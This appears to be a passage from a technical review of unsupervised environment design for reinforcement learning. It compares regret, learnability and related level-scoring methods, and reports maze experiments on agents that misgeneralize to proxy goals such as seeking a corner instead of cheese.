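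Learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on a level, and it does not approximate regret. It is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. The formula can be read as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, *p*, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − *p*. It is also the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome.

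### What the scores favored in a robot-navigation test

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested how these scores behave in JaxNav, a simulator they built to resemble real robot navigation. A wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, which it detects only through simulated laser range readings. The researchers ran their best agent trained by level replay with MaxMC on randomly sampled levels, and from these selected 2,500 spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They ran the agent again on ten parallel copies of each level, for 512 steps per copy, and compared the average scores with the success rates.

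MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often ranked alongside those it was still learning. In a solvable level with a pass-or-fail reward, regret is roughly 1 − *p*, where *p* is the success rate, so a score that rises with the success rate ranks levels in the opposite order to regret.

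Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings for the critic to predict returns well. For example, if the agent solves a maze every time but the critic predicts a return of only 0.6, both positive value loss and MaxMC give the maze a score of about 0.4, although its regret is 0. A maze that the agent solves half the time, and for which the critic correctly predicts 0.5, has an average positive value loss of only 0.25.

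The team's alternative, Sampling for Learnability, chooses levels without the critic's predictions. By default, it tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of each training batch comes from these levels and half from new random ones. The method adds little computing time only when simulation is fast, and it applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

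To compare training methods, the researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels and measured each agent's success rate on the levels where it did worst. In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success rates over the full set, but agents trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on their worst levels. The same was true in Minigrid, the standard set of grid mazes for UED research, where these agents also did better on their worst levels.

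The same algorithm comes close to selecting levels by exact regret when it uses 1 − *p* as the score and chooses only from solvable levels. This version was the only method to match learnability both on the worst JaxNav levels and on a set of hand-designed ones. The same score did badly when the sampler could also return unsolvable levels, which always get the maximum score of 1. Regret therefore seems to be a good basis for choosing levels, provided the designer can distinguish unsolvable levels from solvable ones that the agent fails.

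Learnability has since spread to other forms of UED. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which uses language models to write levels, adopted it because of these findings.

### Building the maze as the agent explores it

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (January 2026), Mead, Lacerda and colleagues raise more general objections to both critic-based scores. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than predicted, but a challenging level should usually make it do worse. MaxMC can be high only after at least one good episode, which is unlikely in the hardest levels.

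Their own score, maximized negative advantage (MNA), starts from a lower bound on regret. Suppose the level is deterministic and the critic is exact. At any step, some policy could achieve a return equal to the reward collected so far plus the value of continuing from there. The best possible return is therefore at least the highest such sum over the episode. Subtracting the critic's value at the start, which is the current policy's expected return, gives the lower bound.

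Real critics overestimate some values, so the score covers only a limited number of steps. For a window of *n* steps, it is the highest sum within the window minus the sum at the window's end. If a mouse reaches a junction with a value of 0.8, takes a wrong turn and ends the window at a value of 0.3, the difference is 0.5, ignoring discounting. MNA combines windows of different lengths and averages over the episode. Since a critic may also assign high values in an impossible level, the method sets the score to 0 if the agent has never solved the level.

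Mead and colleagues also developed DEGen, in which a trained generator fills in each part of the maze only when the agent first sees it. The generator can then receive a reward for each part as the agent explores, instead of a single reward for the finished maze. This also avoids generating parts that the agent never sees.

The researchers tested both ideas in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key and walk around the door. A small minority require the key, and those are the hard ones to learn. Rare distinguishing levels pose a similar problem. In the key-and-door mazes, level replay did extremely badly with positive value loss or MaxMC, and Sampling for Learnability also did badly. Level replay with MNA was the best of the existing designs, but DEGen with MNA did better, and its lead widened as the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 squares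 to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21.

DEGen takes about four times as long to train as level replay or ACCEL, and it needs a simulator that can identify which parameters determine what the agent is about to see. Identifying them is easy on a grid but much harder in a 3D game or with a real robot's sensors.

*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores a level by how much training on it would change the policy. The algorithm makes a trial update after an episode, records the squared size of the change in the policy's parameters, divided by the step size, and discards the update. For a small step straight up the gradient, this quantity approximates the improvement in the training objective. Yuan and colleagues present this derivation only as motivation, because practical training algorithms do not take such steps. On unfamiliar Minigrid mazes, PACE reached an interquartile mean score (the average of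 the middle half of results) of 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the strongest alternative.

### How the scores treat a corner-seeking mouse

All these studies judged scores by the skill of the resulting agents. A score can help produce skilled agents and still fail to detect a proxy goal. A calculation from the formulas illustrates this, though it is not a published experiment. Suppose that a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze. It earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. In the first maze, the cheese is within easy reach but well off the mouse's route. In the second, the mouse chooses at random between several routes to the corner and crosses the cheese on one attempt in ten. The third is an ordinary maze with the cheese in the corner, which the mouse solves only half the time because the walls are confusing. Suppose also that the critic correctly predicts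 the mouse's average return in each maze throughout the episode.

| Score | Cheese elsewhere, never reached | Cheese elsewhere, reached in 10% of attempts | Cheese in the corner, reached in 50% of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact regret | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| MaxMC, after at least one success where success occurs | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average positive value loss, with λ = 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
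| Learnability | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The first maze has the highest possible regret, but every practical score in the table gives it 0. MaxMC compares the mouse with its own best attempt so far, so this maze gets the same score as one where walls seal off the cheese. A single lucky success changes this by permanently raising Rₘₐₓ to 1. But a mouse that reaches the cheese in 1% of attempts has only about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

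MNA has the same problem, since it gives 0 to any level the agent has never solved. PAIRED also needs a success, but it can come from the antagonist. Even a corner-seeking antagonist may reach the cheese by chance, and because the gap uses the antagonist's best return, one success is enough to make the gap large.

Another weakness of learnability is that it ranks the second maze below the ordinary one, although the second has almost twice the regret. Under the default settings of Sampling for Learnability, the designer drops a maze with a score of 0.09 whenever more than 1,000 of the 5,000 candidates have success rates between 10% and 90%. The maze may be dropped only temporarily, because as the mouse masters the ordinary mazes, their learnability falls toward 0 and the maze with the misplaced cheese moves up the ranking. But if the mouse never reaches the cheese, the maze stays at the bottom.

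The critic may make the problem worse. In the CoinRun experiment, its predictions were highest at the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. If the mouse's critic similarly predicted 0.9 on the way to the corner, the MaxMC score of the second maze would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. But the critic's predictions in the first maze would be badly wrong, and some scores can detect that. The original replay score counts errors in both directions, and PACE would probably register a sizable policy update. This signal would fade as the critic learned that the corner was worthless in that maze, and an unsolvable maze could also produce it.

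Theorem 2 provides no useful guarantee when the regret estimate is wrong by the full range of returns, as in the first maze. The estimate can be corrected with solutions that don't depend on the agent's usual behavior, such as those from a path-finding program, a more exploratory second agent or human demonstrations. In a small maze, random exploration may be enough.

### Whether the agent and the designer settle down

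Even with exact regret, the agent and the designer may never reach the equilibrium that the guarantees assume. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that Dennis and colleagues analyzed a game with a finite list of deterministic policies, while PAIRED trains neural networks on both sides. The resulting optimization problem lacks convex or concave structure for either side, and training such systems is often unstable.

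Their method, NCC, simplifies the designer's part. Instead of a network that builds levels, the designer has a fixed list of levels and adjusts the probability of drawing each one. It maximizes

expected score + weight × entropy

where entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The entropy term stops the designer from putting everything on a single level, and it ensures that the designer has exactly one best response to each policy. The designer also learns much faster than the agent, so it can keep up as the policy changes.

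Monette and colleagues proved the first convergence guarantee for UED. At some point during training, the algorithm finds a policy that small changes can barely improve against the designer's best response. The proof requires a finite number of levels, a limit on episode length and a smooth policy network. The policy must also give every action some minimum probability, and the designer must do the same for every level. When the permitted error is small, the bound on the number of training steps grows with the inverse fourth power of that error, so halving the error can multiply the bound by 16.

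The theorem does not guarantee that the policy has low worst-case regret. A corner-seeking mouse that almost never reaches the cheese gets almost no information about how to improve, so its policy may also be one that small changes barely affect. The theorem applies only when the designer scores levels by exact regret, not by learnability. The version that the team used in most experiments also departs from the theory, for instance by replacing levels in the list during training.

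The experiments nevertheless add to the case for regret. In Minigrid, where the researchers could calculate regret exactly, NCC with regret did far better than any other method on each agent's worst levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder collection of grid tasks where exact regret was unavailable, NCC clearly beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. For Craftax, a more complex survival game, the researchers extended learnability beyond pass-or-fail tasks. The new score multiplies the spread of the agent's returns in a level by a bell curve that favors levels whose average return is close to the overall average. NCC with this score beat level replay with MaxMC, but so did a version of Sampling for Learnability. The choice of score therefore probably mattered more than the new optimization method.

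### When the agent loses its ability to learn

A designer that relies on the agent's own results also depends on the agent's network staying in good condition. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues studied this in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), using Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics puzzles of varying complexity. They trained agents for 2 billion steps, with five random seeds per method. Under prioritized level replay, the network's parameters kept growing. In the most complex puzzles, its internal representations became less varied, and the critic got worse at ranking situations by how well they would turn out.

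In those puzzles, the designer kept prioritizing levels with low success rates and low learnability. Rutherford and colleagues had found that it can also prioritize levels the agent has already mastered, so critic-based scores can favor levels that are too hard or too easy. Obando-Ceron and colleagues compare the pattern in the puzzles to the stall on irreducible regret that Beukman and colleagues described, but they suggest another possible cause. The levels may be learnable in principle, but the network may have lost some of its ability to learn from them.

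They tested this by keeping the designer's rule the same and making two changes to how the agent learns. Weight clipping limits the size of the network's parameters. HL-Gauss has the critic predict a distribution over ranges of return instead of a single number, which makes it less sensitive to large errors. Together, the changes improved results for prioritized level replay, ACCEL, Sampling for Learnability and domain randomization. In the most complex puzzles, weight clipping accounted for most of the benefit under prioritized level replay.

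The gains lasted when the team extended training on the simplest puzzles to 5 billion steps. The agent's return kept rising with the changes, whereas without them it declined after the first 2 billion steps. The critic's ranking of outcomes also stayed more accurate with the changes, and the unchanged replay rule gave levels lower positive value loss scores. The experiments do not establish which form of deterioration causes the decline, and they cover only one simulator and one training algorithm, PPO. They do show that a level designer's apparent failure can originate in the agent. In a safety application, a falling regret estimate is therefore ambiguous on its own, because it can come from a better policy or from a change in the critic that produces the estimate.

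## Experiments on goal misgeneralization in grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested which goal agents pursued, whereas most tests of level designers measure how skilled the agents become. They trained agents in three kinds of maze, varied how often the training levels distinguished the true goal from a proxy, and compared domain randomization with two regret-based designers. The regret-based designers usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels to produce agents that pursued the true goal, but they depended on good regret estimates and at least a few such levels to start from.

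### Three mazes with a built-in proxy goal

In all three environments, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. An episode lasts at most 128 steps.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
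| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish in separate random places |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first cannot reach the cheese. The main experiments used the version of the input with six redundant dish grids, which favors the proxy goal of reaching the dish.

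In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Keys earn nothing, but when they are scarce, collecting them is almost always worthwhile. In a level with ten keys and three chests, the mouse needs only three keys and wastes any time it spends on the others. The classification of levels is only approximate here, because a mouse loses nothing by picking up extra keys on its way to the chests.

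The three environments are simplified versions of tasks from Langosco and colleagues. In the task that inspired Cheese on a Dish, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In the original Keys and Chests, agents trained with scarce keys went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the on-screen inventory. Training in these two tasks included no distinguishing levels, so it remained unclear how much a few would help.

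### Training with a controlled share of distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed usual and distinguishing levels, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then measured each agent's average return on 256 new distinguishing levels.

The experiments compared domain randomization, which trains on the mixture of levels as it is, with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay keeps and replays the levels with the highest estimated regret, and ACCEL also edits them. Each regret-based method used one of two estimators. One subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever earned there. The other uses an exact solver to calculate the best possible return, which simulates a better estimator than is available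 for most tasks.

All methods updated the policy on the same number of steps, but the regret-based designers used more computing time because they also ran episodes just to score levels. Under the team's settings, these designers simulated about three batches of episodes for every batch they trained on, and their runs took roughly twice as long. However, more training does not seem to close the gap, judging by the longer runs in Cheese on a Dish.

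### How many distinguishing levels each method needed

Every method had a threshold below which its agents stopped pursuing the true goal.

| Environment | Share that domain randomization needed | Regret-based designers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All held at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Held at lower shares than domain randomization |
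| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL with the exact solver held at every positive share, but ACCEL with the best return so far did worse than domain randomization |

ACCEL with the exact solver was the most robust combination. It remained robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Level replay with the best return so far was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

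By a rough calculation from the training settings, 200 million steps of domain randomization cover about 1.6 million mazes if each of the 256 parallel simulations gets its own maze. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of these mazes are distinguishing, which was not enough in Cheese in the Corner. ACCEL draws about as many new random mazes over a run, so at a share of 0.001% it would encounter only about 16 distinguishing ones. With the exact solver, these were enough because ACCEL could keep them, make edited copies and train on them repeatedly.

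The researchers confirmed this explanation by tracking which levels each designer chose. Both designers picked distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would, except in Keys and Chests when they used the best return so far. They picked fewer distinguishing levels when these were rarer in the underlying mixture. When the mixture contained none, the designers in the main experiments could not pick any, because random sampling never produced a distinguishing level and ACCEL's edits could not turn a usual level into one.

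The figures for domain randomization can be compared with those from CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure with a share of 2%. Their agents normally trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, so 2% would be about 2,000 levels, each played many times. Higher shares reduced the failure further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun. The share needed differs between environments, though. Domain randomization succeeded with about 1% in Cheese on a Dish, even though the input favored the dish, but failed with 1% in Cheese in the Corner. The threshold in CoinRun could be lower than 2%, since Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller positive share.

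### Checking that a low score means a wrong goal

An agent that gets lost also earns a low return on distinguishing levels, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two further measurements to rule out this explanation.

They first tested the agents on the usual levels. Every method produced agents with high returns in both cheese environments, whatever the share of distinguishing levels in training. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except that agents trained only on levels with many keys did worse when keys were scarce.

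The researchers then scored the agents on distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, which they never used for training. A mouse got 1 for its first visit to the corner, or for reaching the dish. Proxy scores were high where true returns were low, so the agents could still navigate the mazes but went to the wrong place.

The evidence is weaker in Keys and Chests, where the proxy goal is hard to define. The team measured the average number of keys in the mouse's inventory. A mouse can use at most three keys in a distinguishing level, so carrying more suggests that it is collecting too many. But a mouse could also carry extra keys because it is bad at finding chests.

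Langosco and colleagues proposed a more formal test. It compares how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a simple fixed rule, such as always turning left at a wall. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test put the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal at more than 99.9% for a path that led efficiently to the wrong square, and at about 7% for a path that wandered at random. The researchers generated these paths artificially instead of taking them from trained agents, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

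### A bad regret estimate can be worse than none

Keys and Chests is the only environment where a regret-based designer did worse than domain randomization, because of the designer's estimate of the best possible return.

An estimator that uses the highest return so far can detect high regret only after the agent has done well by chance at least once. This happens fairly often in a small maze with one piece of cheese, especially early in training, which probably explains why the estimator worked at a share of 1% in Cheese in the Corner.

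The mouse needs a longer run of luck to open three chests in a maze with ten keys and three chests than in a usual level, which has three keys and ten chests, although both allow at most three openings. Suppose that in the maze with ten keys, the mouse opens one chest in every attempt and has never opened more. Ignoring discounting, its regret is 2 if all three chests are within reach, but the estimator returns 1 − 1 = 0. If the mouse opens three chests in a lucky attempt at the usual level, the estimator can rank that level higher even if the mouse's true regret is lower there.

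Discounting does not help to reveal the problem. With the team's discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour reduces a chest's value by only about 5%, so a mouse that collects too many keys loses much of its return only if it runs out of time before opening the chests.

ACCEL seems to have suffered more from this error than level replay did. It can multiply levels, which helps when the estimates are good, but when they are bad it can fill its buffer with copies of the wrong levels. Replacing only the estimator with the exact solver made ACCEL robust at every positive share in the same environment, so its search for levels was adequate and the estimates caused the failure.

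Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with a separate policy, as PAIRED does, or with a critic's predictions. But the separate policy may learn the same proxy as the first, and a critic can learn a proxy too, as the one in CoinRun did.

### Blind spots in an otherwise robust agent

An agent can fail completely on a few levels and still have a high average return. To look for such failures, the team fixed the maze layout and the mouse's starting square, and placed the cheese in each of 122 squares. They mapped each agent's average return for each cheese position.

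Agents trained with more advanced designers, or with more distinguishing levels, generally succeeded at more cheese positions. But some agents that did well overall still had blind spots, isolated cheese positions where they earned little. The minimax regret guarantee concerns the worst level, so it does not apply to an agent with even one blind spot where the cheese is reachable. The maps cover one maze and one of eight training runs per setting, so they don't show how common blind spots are.

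ACCEL's edits may have contributed. In the main experiments, they could change the walls and the mouse's starting square but not the cheese's position, so every edited copy of a distinguishing maze had its cheese in the same place as the original. At a share of 0.001%, with around 16 originals, the designer could cover only a small fraction of the possible cheese positions, and the agent had to generalize to the rest.

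Another experiment tested this kind of generalization directly by restricting the cheese in the distinguishing training levels to a square region around the top-left corner, then testing the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly for every size of region tried. The regret-based designers again increased the share of distinguishing levels, and in some cases their agents learned to seek the cheese throughout the maze. Theorem 2 does not cover this result, because many of the test levels lay outside what the designers could produce. The result suggests that training levels do not have to include every situation an agent will meet, but it does not guarantee that agents will generalize to the situations left out.

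### Who supplies the missing variation

The main experiments deliberately stopped ACCEL from creating distinguishing levels. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers compared four versions of the method, each of which makes a sequence of 12 small edits to a level. In Cheese in the Corner, they differ in what happens to the cheese:

| Version | What the edits do to the cheese | Result |
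| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity (used in the main experiments) | Leave it where it is | More robust than the constant and binomial versions |
| Constant | Put it in a random place with a probability equal to the training share, and otherwise in the corner | Less robust than identity |
| Binomial | Leave it where it is in about 35% of edited levels, and otherwise do the same as constant | In between |
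| Unrestricted | Always move it to a random place | Finds distinguishing levels even at a share of zero |

The constant version rarely turns a usual level into a distinguishing one, and its edits usually turn distinguishing levels back into usual ones. At a training share of 1%, about 99 of every 100 edited copies of a distinguishing level have the cheese back in the corner. The identity version can't make a distinguishing level from a usual one, but it keeps the cheese away from the corner in every copy of a distinguishing level. At low shares, preserving the few distinguishing levels already found was therefore more useful than a small chance of making new ones.

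The unrestricted version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels regardless of their share of the training levels, and it did so with either estimator. Even when the random generator always put the cheese in the corner, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization because its edits added the variation that the generator lacked.

This success is less impressive because the developers still had to let the edits move the cheese. In such a simple maze, developers who think of that could just as well place the cheese at random in the training levels, and domain randomization would then work too. The experiment shows that a designer can overcome a bad training distribution, but only if its edits can produce the right levels.

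A regret-based designer would have a clearer advantage in a simulator with hundreds of parameters, where nobody knows which one separates the true goal from a proxy. Developers would only have to let each parameter vary, and the designer would concentrate on the changes that produce regret. The maze experiments do not test this, since the unrestricted edits moved the cheese every time. A designer also would not help with features that developers treat as fixed and leave out of the simulator. Shah and colleagues point out that developers often fail to include the relevant variety even in image classification, which is much simpler.

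### Preferences left over from earlier training

A level designer changes the training distribution as the agent learns, so the agent may already prefer the proxy by the time the designer has found and copied enough distinguishing levels. Brown and Young's experiments on agents trained in one or two stages are relevant to whether later levels can correct an early preference, although they did not use a level designer.

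In each training stage, their agents spent 3 million steps in 8-by-8 mazes learning to reach one kind of object. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. An agent that had learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned any reward in the second stage.

Brown and Young explain such results with a model they call latent policy gradients. In the model, each feature has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a target raises the values of its features until the target reaches a fixed total. In a simplified version, all features start at 0 and learn equally fast, and the total is 1. The model then gives these values:

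| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent already values a red cross at 0.5 because it is red. The second stage adds only the remaining 0.5, split between red and cross. The agent ends up valuing crosses half as much as it would have without the first stage. Its preference for diamonds does not change, because nothing in the second stage penalizes it.

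The full model lets some features learn faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. They measured the average gap between predicted and observed choices as a KL divergence, for which 0 is a perfect prediction:

| Version of the model | Average error |
| --- | --- |
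| Full model | 0.151 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Considers only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 |

Earlier training clearly matters, since ignoring it makes the predictions much worse. The order of the stages has little effect on average, but it can matter when the two targets share a feature. For a level designer, this suggests that what the agent trains on over the whole run usually matters more than the order.

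The model also gives a reason to expect distinguishing levels to work better than training on a new target. When a maze contains another object that the agent might choose, training raises the value of the target's features and lowers the value of the other object's features. In a maze with the cheese away from the corner, the corner is always an alternative, so training should weaken the preference for the corner as well as strengthen the preference for the cheese. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has yet tested it with a level designer.

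Brown and Young trained one agent per sequence, with one type of network and one abrupt change of target. A designer changes the mix of levels gradually and in response to the agent, which could make early preferences easier to correct.

### Small mazes and no replication so far

Abdel Sadek and colleagues presented their work at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2025. It appears that no one has independently replicated it. Researchers who want to try can use *jaxgmg*, a public code library of environments and baseline agents for studying goal misgeneralization, although its developers describe it as unfinished.

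*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study that does not use a level designer. In it, an agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal that is always in the top-right corner during training. The agent's policy is a decision tree that people can read, and the tree showed that the agent had learned to solve the training maze but had not learned the general goal. The case study then used mazes with the goal and the lava in new places as a test. Reading the policy can expose a wrong goal without levels that distinguish it from the intended one, but only if the policy is simple enough to read.

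The main experiments were small. Each training run took less than two hours on one GPU, and all the experiments together took about 3,900 GPU-hours. The researchers also knew the proxy goals in advance and built each environment around one of them. A real training environment may contain many unidentified proxies, and levels that distinguish one proxy from the intended goal may not distinguish another.

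The most robust results relied on the exact solver, which would be hard to extend even to slightly larger versions of the same tasks. In the cheese environments, it only has to find a shortest path. In Keys and Chests, it checks 21,600 orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests. For a level with five keys and ten chests, the team's formula gives about 152 million orders.

The mazes were also unusually easy to observe. At every step, the agent's input included the whole layout, its own position and the position of every remaining object, so it always had the information it needed to choose the right action.

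## Information hidden from the agent

Most agents see much less of a level than the mouse in the cheese mazes. In the standard Minigrid mazes, the agent sees only a 5-by-5 window in front of it, and a car's camera may not show how slippery the road is. Two levels can look identical but require different actions, which weakens the guarantee of Theorem 2. During training, hidden information can also cause the designer to get stuck on levels from which the agent can learn nothing more, and to skew what the agent learns about how common hidden conditions are.

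### Regret that no policy can avoid

Suppose the mouse starts between two closed boxes, and only one contains cheese. Opening a box takes one step and ends the episode, with a return of 1 for the cheese and 0 for the empty box. The cheese is on the left in one level and on the right in the other, and the mouse cannot tell which level it is in. If it opens the left box with probability *q*, its regret is 1 − *q* in the first level and *q* in the second. The worst-case regret is lowest at *q* = 0.5, where the regret is 0.5 in both levels. This remaining regret is irreducible because regret compares the mouse with the best policy for each level separately, and that policy opens the correct box.

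According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), an agent with missing information can still achieve zero regret if one action is optimal in every situation that fits what it has observed. Irreducible regret arises only when those situations call for conflicting actions. Its size also depends on how much reward the agent must give up to find out more. If the mouse could take one step to look inside a box first, then with γ = 0.9 it would always earn 0.9, and its regret would fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

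### How a designer gets stuck

If the two box levels are added to a level space of ordinary mazes in which the mouse sees everything, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5. Any policy that opens the boxes at random and keeps its regret in the mazes at or below 0.5 is therefore a minimax regret policy. Cheese eight steps away is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so a minimax regret policy could send the mouse to the top-left corner whenever the cheese is at least that far away. The designer keeps choosing the box levels because regret is higher there. If the mouse already has the proxy goal by then, further training does not remove it.

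Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation. In their main example, some levels are T-shaped mazes where the agent must turn left or right without seeing the goal, earning 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Turning at random gives a regret of 1. In ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns at most 0.9, so an agent that never reaches it has a regret of at most 0.9. A perfect regret-maximizing designer would eventually supply only T-mazes, and an agent that fails every ordinary maze would still satisfy minimax regret.

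Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for irreducible regret in Theorem 3, which adds a term to the error bound of Theorem 2:

*g* = smallest achievable worst-case regret − smallest achievable average regret in deployment

If a policy is within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret, its true return in deployment is within ε + *g* of the best that any policy could earn with the same observations. The proof is similar to that of Theorem 2. The policy's average regret in deployment is at most its worst-case regret. Some of that average is unavoidable for every policy, and subtracting it leaves the shortfall from the best available policy. With ε = 0.02, the bound works out as follows:

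| Levels in deployment | Unavoidable average regret | Gap *g* | Largest possible shortfall under the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary mazes only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Boxes, cheese equally often on each side | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Boxes, cheese on the left 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the mouse never encounters a box in deployment, yet including boxes in the level space loosens the bound from 0.02 to 0.52. This complicates the advice to make the level space as broad as possible. A broader space is more likely to contain levels that expose an unknown proxy goal, but also levels that loosen the bound as the boxes do.

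Scoring levels by learnability instead of regret does not reliably solve this problem. A mouse that opens boxes at random succeeds half the time, so both box levels get the maximum score of 0.25. The scores fall to 0 if the mouse settles on one side, but not if the outcome depends on chance events in the level itself, because returns then vary whatever the mouse does. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic tasks, as do Monette and colleagues in their extension of it. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025), which ranks tasks by how much results vary between attempts, also leaves tasks with random outcomes to future work.

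### Refining minimax regret in rounds

Beukman and colleagues address this with a stricter objective called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It uses the fact that the agent can often tell ordinary levels from those where the designer is stuck. In the steps below, a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode.

1. Train the agent and the designer until neither can improve, and record which levels the designer still uses.
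2. Fix the agent's behavior in every history that its policy can produce in those levels.
3. Remove those levels from the designer's options and let it maximize regret over the rest. The agent may change its behavior only in histories that remain open.
4. Repeat until the designer has used every level.

Each round keeps the worst-case regret over the whole level space at its minimum and never increases the worst-case regret over the levels that remain. For the mouse, the first round locks in the random choice between boxes. Ordinary mazes look different from the start, so later rounds can still change the mouse's behavior there, and the designer now finds the most regret in mazes with cheese far from the corner. The method helps less if a distinguishing level looks like a box level until after the crucial choice, because the locked-in behavior then applies there too.

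Beukman and colleagues show that reapplying minimax regret after each new observation can increase regret. In their example, an agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after receiving a clue that is right 99% of the time. Always following the clue wins $98 on average, so the regret is $2 in either level. But both levels are still possible after the agent sees the clue, and minimax regret doesn't depend on how probable each one is. Applying it at that point therefore leads the agent to bet at random, which raises the regret to $100.

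The team's algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates these rounds with a series of level buffers. In the tests, it ran robust level replay on each buffer for a fixed number of iterations before starting a new one. It rejected any new level whose observations fully matched those of a level in an earlier buffer. A single network was trained throughout, but only on the parts of episodes that it could distinguish from earlier levels.

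Both ordinary level replay and ReMiDi scored levels by regret against the best possible return, which the researchers calculated or, for simulated robots, approximated with a fully trained policy. Level replay's failures are therefore probably not due to poor regret estimates. In one test, an agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The reward was 1 for the correct lever and −1 for a wrong one in levels that showed the answer, and 10 or −10 in levels that hid it. Guessing in a hidden-answer level gives a regret of about 19.7, while regret in a visible-answer level is never more than 2. Ordinary level replay therefore trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its agents failed even when they could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agents guessed equally well when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible.

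In the maze experiments, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Level replay almost never trained agents on the ordinary mazes, and its agents solved fewer test mazes than ReMiDi's. The same happened when the designer could blindfold the agent, although level replay's agents still solved many test mazes.

The researchers also trained simulated robots to walk. Some levels distorted the robot's movements, while others offered a reward of 10,000 or −10,000 for an action that the robot had to guess. The average returns for walking without disturbances were:

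| Robot | Level replay | ReMiDi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

None of these experiments included a proxy goal. The agents trained by level replay failed because they had too little practice, so the results are only indirect evidence that ReMiDi protects against goal misgeneralization.

ReMiDi also has drawbacks. In theory, it has to reach an equilibrium in every round and may need as many rounds as there are levels, though in practice the researchers used two to four buffers. The algorithm also has to know whether a history could have occurred in an earlier level. The researchers could check this exactly because their environments were deterministic, but in a stochastic environment a learned model would have to estimate it.

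Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their tests to produce irreducible regret, and that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly, they say, because current designers estimate regret poorly. The Keys and Chests results show a need for better estimators, but these could make stagnation more common.

### When training teaches the wrong odds

Under ReMiDi, the mouse chooses between the boxes at random. If the cheese is on the left in 90% of deployment levels, that policy earns 0.5 on average, while always opening the left box earns 0.9. The refined policy is consistent with Bayes' rule, but its prior comes from the designer's choice of levels, not from the real world.

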